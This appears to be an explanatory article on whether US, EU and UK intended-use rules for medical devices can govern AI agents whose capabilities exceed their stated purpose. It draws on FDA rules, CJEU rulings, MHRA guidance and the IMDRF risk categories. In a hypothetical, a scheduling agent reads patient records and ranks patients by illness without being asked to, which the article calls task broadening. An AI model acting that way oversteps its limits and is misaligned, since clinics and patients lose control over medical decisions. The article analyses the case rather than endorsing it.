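# Regulating AI agents by intended use when their capabilities exceed their stated purpose

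## What is intended-use regulation, and what is an AI agent?

Intended-use regulation is the approach in medical device law in which regulators start from what a manufacturer says a product is for when deciding whether to regulate it, and how strictly. This is easy for a blood pressure cuff, which is sold to measure blood pressure and can do nothing else of medical interest, so a regulator who knows its purpose knows nearly everything worth testing.

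AI agents are harder to regulate by intended use. An agent is a software system that works through several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Suppose a company sells clinics an agent for arranging appointments. The agent needs access to a patient's record to find the right slot. The company sells it for scheduling, but the AI model inside it can also do a fair amount of medical work, such as summarising the record, writing a program to analyse it and drafting a treatment plan.

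Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom start from a product's intended use, which EU and UK laws call "intended purpose". Can this approach govern a product that can do far more than its stated purpose, and that may take on new tasks after it is sold?

### Why device law starts from purpose

A physical description is seldom enough to determine whether an object is medical. A cook can use a small digital scale to weigh flour, and a nurse on a neonatal ward can use the same scale to work out how much of a drug to give a two-kilogram baby. A ten per cent error that spoils a cake in the kitchen causes an overdose on the ward. If a toymaker puts the scale in a child's play set, the main worry is that a toddler could swallow the battery. The regulator needs to know the purpose to work out which harms to look for, who would suffer them, and what the manufacturer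 ought to prove before selling the product.

Regulating by intended use also makes testing possible. A laboratory can determine in a week whether a scale weighs newborns to within a few grams when a nurse uses it, but testing whether a product is safe in general would never end. Makers of kitchen scales also don't have to file clinical evidence.

Intended-use regulation is vulnerable because the manufacturer writes the statement of purpose and often has reason to write it narrowly. Regulators therefore apply legal tests of intent that can consider evidence beyond the label, though they usually start with the manufacturer's own claims.

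### The American system in outline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article whose intended use is to diagnose a disease or another condition, to prevent, treat, ease or cure a disease, or to change the body's structure or the way it works. It excludes drugs by ruling out articles that achieve their main purpose through chemical action in the body. The definition depends mostly on what an article is intended to do, so the ability to diagnose a disease does not by itself make an article a device.

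Software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device can itself meet the definition of a medical device. Regulators call this software as a medical device (SaMD). An app that assesses photographs of moles would qualify, but the code that runs an infusion pump would not, because it is part of the pump.

In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the device definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), these include software intended for the administrative support of a health care facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, or for serving as electronic patient records. Some software that advises clinicians is also excluded if it meets conditions such as letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation.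 Congress defined these exclusions by purpose too. Because scheduling is administrative support, the appointment agent is not a device when judged by its stated purpose, and the FDA has authority only over software functions that are devices.

Some software may well be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against it, a policy called enforcement discretion. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, gives medication reminders and weight logging as typical examples. The FDA does not expect their makers to apply for review or even to register the product.

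Products that remain inside the system fall into three risk classes: Class I for low risk (a tongue depressor), Class II for moderate risk (the blood pressure cuff) and Class III for high risk (a pacemaker). Manufacturers in every class must meet general requirements such as reporting adverse events and running a quality system. The class largely determines what has to happen before sale, and there are three main routes to market:

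- **510(k) notification**, named after a section of the Act, is the usual route for Class II. The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance.
- **De Novo classification** is for devices of low or moderate risk that are new enough to have no predicate. A successful request creates a device type that later products can use as theirs.
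- **Premarket approval (PMA)** is the strictest route and applies to Class III. The manufacturer has to supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

About 96 per cent of the AI-enabled medical devices on the FDA's public list reached the market through the 510(k) route, which compares a new product with an older one that has the same intended use. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, by the physician and futurist Bertalan Mesko, counted 1,614 devices as of September 2026: 1,553 through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Intended use first brings a product under the law and then, for most AI devices, determines what the FDA will compare it with.

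### Europe, the United Kingdom and the international forum

In the EU, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that its device meets the requirements of the Medical Device Regulation, and then puts the CE mark on it. No central agency clears devices the way the FDA does. For most devices in the lowest risk class, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone. Above that class, an independent organisation called a notified body has to examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. National authorities appoint and supervise the notified bodies, and manufacturers pay their fees.

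The United Kingdom kept a similar system when it left the EU. Its regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and the organisations that assess devices for the market in Great Britain are called approved bodies. Great Britain still accepts many devices with a CE mark. In both systems, the manufacturer's intended purpose determines whether a product is a device and largely determines its class.

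Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group whose members include the American, European, British and Japanese regulators. The IMDRF published the standard definition of software as a medical device in 2013 and a scheme for sorting such software by risk in 2014. Its documents have no legal force, but members borrow from them when they write their own rules and guidance.

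### Foundation models, agents and tools

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Generative AI produces new content such as text or images. People often treat the two terms as interchangeable, which causes confusion in medicine because a product can use a foundation model without generating anything in the ordinary sense. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product that uses a foundation model for a single stated purpose, which is to detect suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and show where they are.

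A language model on its own turns input text into output text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, with a short description of each. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it, for example a calendar tool and a date range. The software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. The loop continues until the task is finished or a limit stops it.

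A tool is any program, database or service the agent can call, such as a calendar, a search function for patient records, an email account or a system for ordering laboratory tests. Many agents also have a tool that runs code, so they can write their own tools for tasks for which no tool was supplied.

An agent's capabilities therefore depend on both its model and its tools. If the appointment agent has only a calendar, any treatment plan it drafts is only text on a receptionist's screen. If the same agent can write to the patient's record or the ordering system, its output can reach a patient without anyone retyping it. A developer can withhold tools fairly easily, but removing medical knowledge from a general-purpose model is much harder, so a company may ship a scheduling product that can answer questions about pharmacology even though the company never wanted that ability.

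### Capability, stated purpose and actual use

Arguments about regulating agents often conflate what a system can do (its capability), what its maker says it is for (its stated purpose), and what it does in practice (its actual use). For example, a company may sell a clinic an agent for booking appointments, even though the agent can also draft a treatment plan. If a receptionist asks the agent whether a patient with chest pain can wait until Thursday, and it answers, its actual use now includes medical advice. Neither the sales brochure nor a test of the booking function would have revealed this. Finding out what an agent can do requires testing it, and its stated purpose appears in the maker's claims, but its actual use shows up only in logs, complaints and observation.

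A product's excess capability is what it can do beyond its stated purpose. It exists whether or not anyone uses it, and it is not new or alarming in itself. A scalpel, for example, can also open letters. Off-label use is the use of an authorised product for a purpose, patient group or setting outside its authorisation, and it has long been part of medicine.

Agents can do something that the older categories don't describe well. Suppose the clinic tells its agent to fill cancelled slots as sensibly as possible, and the agent reads the waiting patients' records and ranks them by how ill they seem, which is triage. The company never advertised triage and the clinic never explicitly asked for it, but the agent did it as a step towards filling the slots. This is task broadening, in which an agent takes on, in use, a kind of task that its stated purpose does not cover. In off-label use, a person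 has normally chosen to depart from the label, but here it is hard to say who that person would be.

The intended use of a generative product can be unclear even when the product isn't autonomous. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, noted in August 2026 that these products may accept open-ended inputs, perform multiple tasks and produce variable outputs, which makes it harder to know where a device's intended use ends.

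### What the FDA has authorised so far

The FDA has so far authorised named tasks, whatever kind of model performs them. DeepHealth's chest X-ray product fits that pattern. So does a broader clearance for Aidoc, reported by Imaging Technology News (2026) in January, which covers the use of a single foundation model for 11 acute conditions. In the pivotal study, the product found on average 97 per cent of true cases and correctly did not flag 98 per cent of scans without the condition. Eleven conditions is a lot for one clearance, but because each is named, performance on them can be measured.

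Officially, none of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorised a generative one. Several generative products have a "breakthrough designation", which gives their developers closer contact with the FDA during development and review but does not authorise anyone to sell the product. In November the FDA granted one to software that drafts radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

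One company's account conflicts with the official count of zero. In June 2026 UpDoc (2026), which describes its work as "physician-grade agentic AI", announced an FDA clearance. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, traces the clearance to a 510(k) letter of December 2025 and reports that UpDoc describes its product as the first software as a medical device with patient-facing large language models.

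The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a much more modest product, software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions for taking insulin under a treatment plan their clinician has set. Patients can report their blood sugar and symptoms by voice or text to a component called the "UpDoc Agent". The summary does not mention a language model. It compares UpDoc with an older insulin product, d-Nav, and records the intended use as the same. The only differences in the comparison are the list of supported insulins and a plan for future changes.

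The official statement and the company's may both be true. According to Steptoe, another law firm, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles only the conversation, so the FDA may not regard the device as generative in the sense that matters to the agency. The FDA's records may also not show the model. The agency compiles its list from AI-related terms in public summaries and warns that the list is incomplete. In a 2025 version of the *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA was still only planning to identify devices that use language models. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, suggests that the June announcement may instead refer to a newer clearance whose papers were not yet public. Sources differ on whether the FDA has cleared one such device or none, and the public record does not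 seem to settle the question.

UpDoc may also not be an agent in the full sense. Innolitics reads the 2025 clearance as covering fixed tools and services, in contrast to a model that freely chooses its tools, makes diagnoses and revises the treatment strategy. On this reading, the main danger from the language model is that it passes wrong facts to the algorithm. If a patient says "twelve units" and the model records twenty, the algorithm will calculate correctly from the wrong number.

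The company's ambitions extend beyond insulin. MedTech Spectrum's *UpDoc secures FDA clearance for patient-facing clinical AI platform* lists laboratory orders, coordination with care teams and documentation among the tasks its agents can support. Some of these tasks may not need clearance, since paperwork can count as administrative support. But a hospital that buys the platform gets all the functions together, while the 2025 decision summary covers the insulin instructions.

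Most developers of generative tools have so far avoided the problem by choosing purposes that keep their tools outside device law. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most such tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that companies are concentrating on administrative work until the agency makes its expectations clear. The glucose-sensor maker Dexcom took a similar approach in 2024 when it added a generative feature to a consumer product. The feature analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it did not require a premarket submission.

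## How does a regulator decide what a product is intended for?

A company that sells a generative tool as administrative software relies on regulators accepting its account of the tool's purpose. Regulators in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom differ in what other evidence they can use to challenge that account. These differences matter when a product can do much more than its brochure describes.

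### The American test

The FDA's rule, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Under the current text (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), that intent can be shown by what those people say or write, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances of its distribution. It can also change after the first sale. If a distributor buys a massager and resells it as a treatment for arthritis, the distributor has to supply labelling for the new use.

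"Objective" means that the seller's own account of its intentions does not settle the matter. In 2013 a federal court tried the people behind the Last Place on Earth, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic marijuana as incense. The judge told the jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information, and they convicted every defendant. In an earlier case, a manufacturer of surgeons' gloves denied that it meant them for medical procedures. The court noted that the only customer, the US government, bought gloves only for medical use, and that the manufacturer packed them with a type of cornstarch used only for surgical gloves.

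The FDA collected these cases in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal, when it last amended the rule. Some companies had argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence. The agency replied that a manufacturer could then escape regulation by not mentioning the real use or by printing something false on the box. By the FDA's account, courts have repeatedly agreed with it, but the Supreme Court has never settled the point. The majority left the question open in a tobacco case in 2000, though four dissenting justices observed that the Act uses the word "intended", not "claimed".

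### What the 2021 amendment changed

Doctors often use devices in ways the label does not cover, and manufacturers tend to hear about it. Under an older version of the FDA's rule, a manufacturer that knew of such a use might have to provide labelling for it, which seemed to treat knowledge of a use as intent. The FDA took six years to rewrite the rule, and a version finalised in 2017 never took effect. Since September 2021, the agency has not regarded a firm as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use or prescribe its device that way.

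One commenter asked the FDA to delete the word "solely", but the agency refused because it wanted to remain free to combine a firm's knowledge of off-label use with other evidence. The law firm Sidley objected in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021) that this made the rule less clear, because such knowledge is still relevant and a manufacturer can't tell in advance how much more evidence would be enough to establish intent. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* was more favorable, calling the new text "a modest improvement".

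The protection is also narrow, and agents may well fall outside it. The FDA explained in a footnote that it covers only products already lawfully on the market for at least one medical use. The clinic's appointment agent is not a device, so its maker could not rely on the protection. The rule also refers only to use by health care providers, whom the FDA defines as licensed or state-authorised professionals. That presumably excludes a receptionist who asks the agent whether a patient with chest pain can wait until Thursday.

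Under the amendment, a product's design can also be evidence of its intended use. The FDA added the words "design or composition" to the rule over objections from industry, though it maintained that it had always considered such evidence. It gave the example of a stent whose size suits a different use from the one its maker claims. Another example was a spacer that was supposedly for releasing one liquid but had holes the right size for a thicker liquid containing a different drug. A commenter asked the FDA not to assert a new intended use based solely on design. The FDA gave no such assurance, and it wrote elsewhere in the same document that a single piece of evidence may sometimes be decisive. The rule therefore leaves open whether a design that plainly enables an unapproved use could be enough by itself to establish a new intended use.

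Both examples, however, involve a deliberate design choice, such as the larger holes in the spacer, that makes sense only for the undeclared use. A foundation model's medical knowledge is much weaker evidence of intended use, because a recipe app built on the same model has the same knowledge. The FDA would have a better case if the appointment agent came with a connection to the laboratory ordering system or built-in instructions for ranking patients by urgency, since a developer has to add those on purpose.

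The FDA's treatment of locked software fits this reading. The agency may decide not to review a function in a device's software if the manufacturer has locked it, and the manufacturer must then get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. This works for a discrete function, such as an extra measurement on a heart monitor, but it is harder to see what the manufacturer would lock in a general-purpose model, where medical knowledge is not a separate function.

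### The European test

EU law relies more on the manufacturer's own words. Under Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a device's intended purpose is the use the manufacturer gives for it on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales material, or in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence. The MDR's list does not include the device's design or how users behave. The EU AI Act has a similar definition.

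The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had already given the manufacturer's intention great weight under the directive that preceded the MDR. The Dutch company BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition, according to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012). Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* reports that the company's website described it as not designed for medical uses. A competitor, Brain Products, went to court in Germany, arguing that ActiveTwo was a medical device whatever BioSemi intended and that BioSemi had to certify it. Brain Products lost in two courts, and Germany's highest civil court then referred the question to the CJEU.

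In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the CJEU held that a product falls outside medical device law if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose. The equipment in that case had capabilities beyond its stated purpose. It recorded signals from the heart and could obviously be useful to a cardiologist, but the court did not think this was enough to make it a medical device.

The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had suggested a limit. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* summarizes his view that a product that by its very nature serves only medical purposes must count as a device, even if the manufacturer does not describe it as one. He also thought that a test based on objective factors alone would make it impossible to market equipment for research. His limit would cover an unlabelled pacemaker but seldom an agent built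 on a general-purpose model, which nearly always has some non-medical use.

*Snitem* (C-329/16), decided in 2017, applied the analysis to software. The program helped doctors prescribe drugs by checking for contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. Taylor Wessing (2018), another law firm, explains that the court required software to meet two conditions, one about its objective and the other about the action it produces. On the first, the court repeated from *Brain Products* that use in a medical context is not enough and that the manufacturer must have a specifically medical purpose. It was more lenient on the second, since software can qualify even if it does not act directly in or on the human body, as the legal scholars Minssen, Mimler and Mak note.

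As a result, software that only stores, collects or transmits data is not a device, but software that processes a particular patient's data to produce information that helps a doctor can be one. The appointment agent is administrative software when it finds a free slot. It seems to become a device when it ranks waiting patients by how ill they are, but only if the manufacturer's material describes the ranking. If the agent started ranking patients on its own, the label and brochure would not describe it, and the first condition would probably not be met.

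In July 2026 the CJEU returned to the subject in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a case about blank hospital wristbands. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Zebra Technologies, promoted the bands with statistics on medical errors and a reminder to give the right drug to the right patient. A German trade association argued that this made them medical devices. The court disagreed, holding that only statements about how the product is to be used are decisive, and that Zebra had described the bands solely as a way of identifying patients.

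The court also held that the manufacturer's intention is not sufficient. The product must be objectively capable of a medical function, which a blank wristband is not. Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device?* summarizes the test as depending on both what the manufacturer says about a product and what the product actually does. Both conditions must be met, so the test does not extend the law to excess capability. *Diagramm Halbach* excludes products that are labelled with a medical purpose but have no medical function, and it does not bring in products that have a medical function but no stated medical purpose, which were already outside the law.

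Osborne Clarke warns that a company can't take a device outside the MDR by removing medical language. The best way to reconcile this with the two-part test is probably to look at the language that remains. If a brochure no longer mentions diagnosis but the instructions still explain how to act on a patient's risk score, the manufacturer is still describing a medical use.

Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* also notes that hospitals could later print clinical details on the wristbands, but this did not affect how the court classified them at the point of supply. It is cautious about applying the ruling to other products that customers can adapt, and says a blank or modular product may still be a device if the manufacturer designs or promotes it for a medical purpose. The ruling is therefore encouraging but not conclusive for the manufacturer of an agent that a hospital configures after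 purchase.

### The British test and the intended purpose statement

The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define intended purpose much as EU law does, by the manufacturer's data on the labelling, in the instructions or in promotional material. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) reads the definition from the standpoint of an "objective observer". Its software guidance, *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software as a medical device* (2023), adds the technical documentation and the clinical evaluation report to the evidence. This doesn't go as far as the American rule, but technical documents describe what a product does in far more detail than a brochure.

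The MHRA asks the manufacturer to cover four elements in the statement of intended purpose:

- **Structure and function:** what goes into the software, what comes out, what the user should do with the result, and where it fits in the patient's care.
- **Intended population:** which patients the software is for, and which it is not for.
- **Intended user:** who operates it, with what training and qualifications.
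- **Intended use environment:** the physical setting and the systems with which the software has to work.

The agency illustrates the level of detail with an imaginary eye-scanning product. Its manufacturer first writes that the software is for "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes". This is too vague, because the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. In the improved version, the manufacturer limits the product to early diabetic eye disease in that group, names the compatible scanners and specifies that trained optometrists will use it. The manufacturer also commits to the software detecting at least 97 per cent of cases and clearing at least 88 per cent of unaffected patients.

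A manufacturer's statement of intended purpose has to be testable. If the manufacturer could not run a trial or assemble clinical evidence to show that the product works as stated, the MHRA considers the purpose likely to be inappropriate. A vague statement also requires more evidence, because the MHRA interprets every element as broadly as possible, according to NHS advice to developers. If the manufacturer doesn't specify the patients, for example, the MHRA assumes the largest possible group, and the manufacturer needs evidence for all of them.

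Two of the common faults on the MHRA's list are relevant to agents. One is the multi-purpose product, such as a program with separate modules that predict sepsis and cardiac arrest. Each module may have a clear purpose, but if the manufacturer sells them together as a triage tool, the evidence must cover them all. The other is "function creep", in which updates gradually add functions until the purpose is vague and the evidence no longer fits. The MHRA warns makers of software that is not yet a device that new functions can lead to claims that fall under device law. This warning concerns functions that a manufacturer adds, but an agent can take on new work without an update. The agency has since acknowledged, in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, that AI poses problems for a system built on stable and fairly narrow purposes.

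### Can capability alone prove intent?

The FDA came close to arguing that it can in a dispute with Whoop, a Boston company that makes a fitness wristband. The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025) reports that the agency regarded the wristband as an unregulated wellness product until May 2025, when the company introduced Blood Pressure Insights. Users calibrate this feature once with an ordinary cuff, and the software then estimates their blood pressure each morning from their heart rate and blood flow during sleep.

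The FDA argued in a warning letter to Whoop on 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so a product that does it is intended for diagnosis. It noted that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention those conditions. It also cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, which indicated a target range. Whoop's website had advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the FDA had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The agency's main safety concern was that a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment.

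Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that Whoop would not withdraw the feature. The company relied on the 21st Century Cures Act's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. Whoop's *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* said the feature was not intended to diagnose or treat any condition, and that members learned this from disclaimers during set-up and in the app. Whoop also compared blood pressure to breathing rate, which wearables already track without FDA clearance, and said the agency had not questioned the feature's accuracy.

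*WHOOP, There It Is*, by the industry consultant Blythe Karow (2026), criticizes both the FDA and Whoop. Karow argued that if any measurement that can support a diagnosis makes a product a device, then bathroom scales are devices because weight is associated with obesity, and the wellness exclusion means nothing. The FDA had also given no details of how many people were using the feature to manage hypertension. But Karow thought the phrase "medical-grade" was a serious mistake, and found it damning that Whoop sold the feature in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical.

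The scales example is a good objection to the "inherently associated" argument on its own, but it is less persuasive against the whole letter, because the FDA could also point to the advertising, the coloured gauge and the earlier clearances.

On 17 June 2026 the FDA closed the case with a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified", citing Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling and new wellness guidance from January. Whoop's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called this "a major development", according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature as FDA Officially Drops Its Warning Letter*. The company won in practice, but the FDA did not concede that the feature had never been a device, and no court ruled on the agency's argument.

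Even if the FDA's argument is correct, it doesn't follow that capability alone proves intent. Whoop's software gave a blood pressure estimate to every user who switched the feature on, and the company sold it for that. The dispute was about whether a function the company openly offered was medical. The equivalent for the appointment agent would be a version that shows the receptionist a colour-coded urgency score for each patient. An agent that could produce such a score on request, but whose maker neither offers nor encourages it, is a good deal less like the Whoop case, even though the word "capability" covers both.

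### How much a disclaimer is worth

In the United States, a disclaimer such as "not for medical use" is only one piece of evidence about a product's intended use, and it carries little weight when the other evidence contradicts it. The incense from Duluth was labeled "not for human consumption". In another case, a man sold the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis on a website that described them as "for research only", and a jury convicted him on all 23 counts. These sellers were lying, so their cases are weaker evidence of how a company with a sincere disclaimer would be treated. But the FDA reasoned similarly about Whoop. It found that the company's disclaimers did not outweigh what the product was designed to do, and it took the product's use by people with hypertension as proof that the disclaimers were not working.

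A disclaimer can have much more effect in the EU. BioSemi's statement about ActiveTwo was consistent with how the company sold the system and with what its customers needed, and the product stayed outside medical device law. The statement would have had much less effect if the instructions had described a medical use or, if the Advocate General was right, if the product had no plausible non-medical use. The CJEU said in *Diagramm Halbach* that manufacturers' data must be read from the recipient's perspective, which should make it harder to hide a medical claim behind small print.

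The MHRA's guidance does not directly address general disclaimers, but an objective observer would presumably discount one that contradicts the rest of the manufacturer's material. The agency does require manufacturers to state specific exclusions. For example, stating that a product is unsuitable for people with type 1 diabetes narrows its intended purpose, and if the manufacturer says nothing, the MHRA may treat the product as intended for them too.

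### Which evidence counts where

The American system is the best placed of the three to catch excess capability, because the FDA can use design, knowledge and actual use as evidence even when the manufacturer's claims are all innocent. The FDA still needs some sign that the manufacturer meant the capability to be used, and it must be willing to pursue the case. The British system comes second because, although its legal definition is about as narrow as the European one, the MHRA reads technical documents as well as brochures and interprets vague statements against the manufacturer. The EU test is the easiest for a manufacturer to avoid through careful wording, and the least useful when an agent does medical work that its manufacturer never described.

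| Evidence | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, instructions and advertising | Count | Count if they describe the product's use | Count, as an objective observer would read them |
| Clinical evaluation and technical documents | Can count as relevant evidence | The clinical evaluation counts | Both count under MHRA guidance |
| Design and function | Can help to prove intent | A medical function is necessary but not sufficient | Relevant through the technical documents |
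| Actual use | Can help to prove intent | Not a listed source of intended purpose | Not a listed source, but manufacturers must document foreseeable misuse |
| Manufacturer's knowledge of other uses | Counts, but is not enough alone for use of an authorised device by health care providers | Not a listed source | Not a listed source |
| "Not for medical use" | Weak against contrary evidence | Can be strong if the product has a real non-medical use | Probably weak if other material contradicts it |
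| Excess capability that the manufacturer never mentions | Within reach if design or circumstances suggest intent | Mostly out of reach | Within reach only if the manufacturer's documents reveal it |

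## How does the intended use set the risk class and the evidence required?

Once a product counts as a medical device, its intended use largely determines its risk class, and the class determines how much the manufacturer has to prove before selling it. The international scheme for software comes first here because its reasoning is easier to follow than that of the EU and US rules.

### The international grid

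The IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (document N12, 2014) sorts software into four categories by how much the software's information matters to a decision about a patient's care and how serious the patient's situation is. The manufacturer should state both. Category IV has the highest impact on patients and category I the lowest.

| What the software does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
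|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Only informs clinical management | II | I | I |

The rows classify software by what follows from its output. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if it provides therapy through another product, or if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It counts as driving clinical management if it aids a diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency or detects early signs of disease. It counts as only informing if no prompt action follows, as when a program stores old blood pressure readings for a later appointment.

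A situation is critical if accurate or fast diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid an unnecessary procedure such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment is important to prevent irreversible harm, but the user normally has time to notice a mistake. In a non-serious situation, accuracy still matters but is not vital.

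In the IMDRF's examples, software that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, while software that tracks a lesion's growth in photographs, to supplement what a doctor already uses for the diagnosis, is in category III. More surprisingly, sound therapy for tinnitus shares category III with a system for planning radiation treatment, because the sound therapy treats a condition that the IMDRF counts as serious, while the planning system only aids treatment of a critical one.

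The IMDRF also considers the intended user, and treats a serious situation as critical if lay people will use the software without professional support. It nevertheless puts an insulin dose calculator for diabetic patients in category II, apparently assuming that a professional is supporting them.

When a manufacturer's statement of purpose covers several situations, the software gets the highest category that any of them would produce. Software keeps its own category when it works as a module in a larger system, so a sepsis calculator would stay in its category if an agent called it as a tool. The category doesn't depend on the underlying technology, so a fixed formula and a foundation model with the same stated purpose are classified the same way, no matter how much more the foundation model can do.

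### What the IMDRF added in 2025

The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81, 2025) supplements the grid and also covers software inside hardware devices, which N12 left out. The regulators wanted manufacturers to describe their software much more fully before anyone assigns it a class.

The IMDRF also describes four degrees of autonomy. At the lowest, a person considers the software's output when making a decision. At the next, the output takes effect without approval, but a person supervises and can intervene. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in some cases, and fully autonomous software does so in all cases. In the IMDRF's example, a program checks health records for prediabetes and shows clinicians the patients above a threshold. A clinician reviews every patient the program flags but isn't told about the others.

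Manufacturers should also describe how far users can understand the software's reasoning, and how the software changes over time. Updates might come from the manufacturer, the user or the software itself, and might apply to a single patient or a whole country. These features would distinguish an agent from a fixed calculator, but the IMDRF leaves classification to each country's law and does not say whether, or by how much, a given degree of autonomy should raise the risk category.

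N81 includes a template for the statement of intended use, with blanks for the medical purpose, condition, patients, users, setting, contraindications, inputs, outputs and place in the workflow. The IMDRF advises manufacturers to avoid "excessively general and/or open-ended language". Most of the blanks are no harder to fill in for an agent than for other software, but the inputs and outputs are difficult because an agent that can write its own tools may fetch data and produce results its manufacturer did not foresee.

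Because experts do not agree on how to calculate the probability that software will fail, the IMDRF suggests assuming that it will fail (a probability of 1) and estimating the risk from other factors. It also recommends categorising software before taking any risk controls into account. Under that approach, a manufacturer could not get a lower category for an agent by adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

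### Rule 11 in the EU

The MDR has four classes, and Rule 11 in its Annex VIII assigns most software to one of them:

- **Class III:** software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions, if those decisions could cause death or an irreversible decline in someone's health.
- **Class IIb:** the same kind of software, if the decisions could cause a serious decline or lead to surgery. Software that monitors vital signs is also here if changes in them could mean immediate danger.
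- **Class IIa:** other software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions, and other software that monitors bodily processes.
- **Class I:** all other software.

The main practical divide is between class I and the higher classes, because manufacturers need a notified body for devices in class IIa and above. Very little medical software falls in class I, since almost any useful medical program provides information for a decision.

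In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Rule 11 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). A Commission official said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk and to avoid pushing software into higher classes, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects some software to move to a lower class, and products that drop far enough to no longer need assessment by a notified body.

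Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Covington thinks the new rule could let a broader range of software into class I. The Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the classification changes modest and predicts that almost all device software will stay in class IIa or above. The Commission's text was still a proposal in late September 2026. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* predicted then that the opportunity to shape parts of it would end that autumn.

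### The American comparison

The FDA has no equivalent of Rule 11. A device that goes through the 510(k) route takes the class of the predicate its manufacturer chooses. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the comparison with the predicate as a series of questions.

The FDA first asks whether the new device and its predicate have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose or function. The new device may still have different "indications for use", the particular diseases and patients it is for. A different indication creates a new intended use only if it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, so that the predicate no longer offers a meaningful comparison. For example, the FDA had cleared a surgical device for destroying heart tissue. When the manufacturer wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the FDA decided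 that this was a new intended use. Surgeons would have to make a complex pattern of scars, which carried a greater risk of damaging the heart, and only a study of patients could show whether their heart rhythm improved.

The FDA then compares the technology. Differences are common and usually acceptable, but they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness either. A laser for dissecting embryos failed this test when compared with a mechanical instrument with the same intended use, because the laser raised the question of how heat affects an embryo and the older instrument did not. A language model that can invent a symptom might well fail the same test when compared with a predicate that runs a fixed formula.

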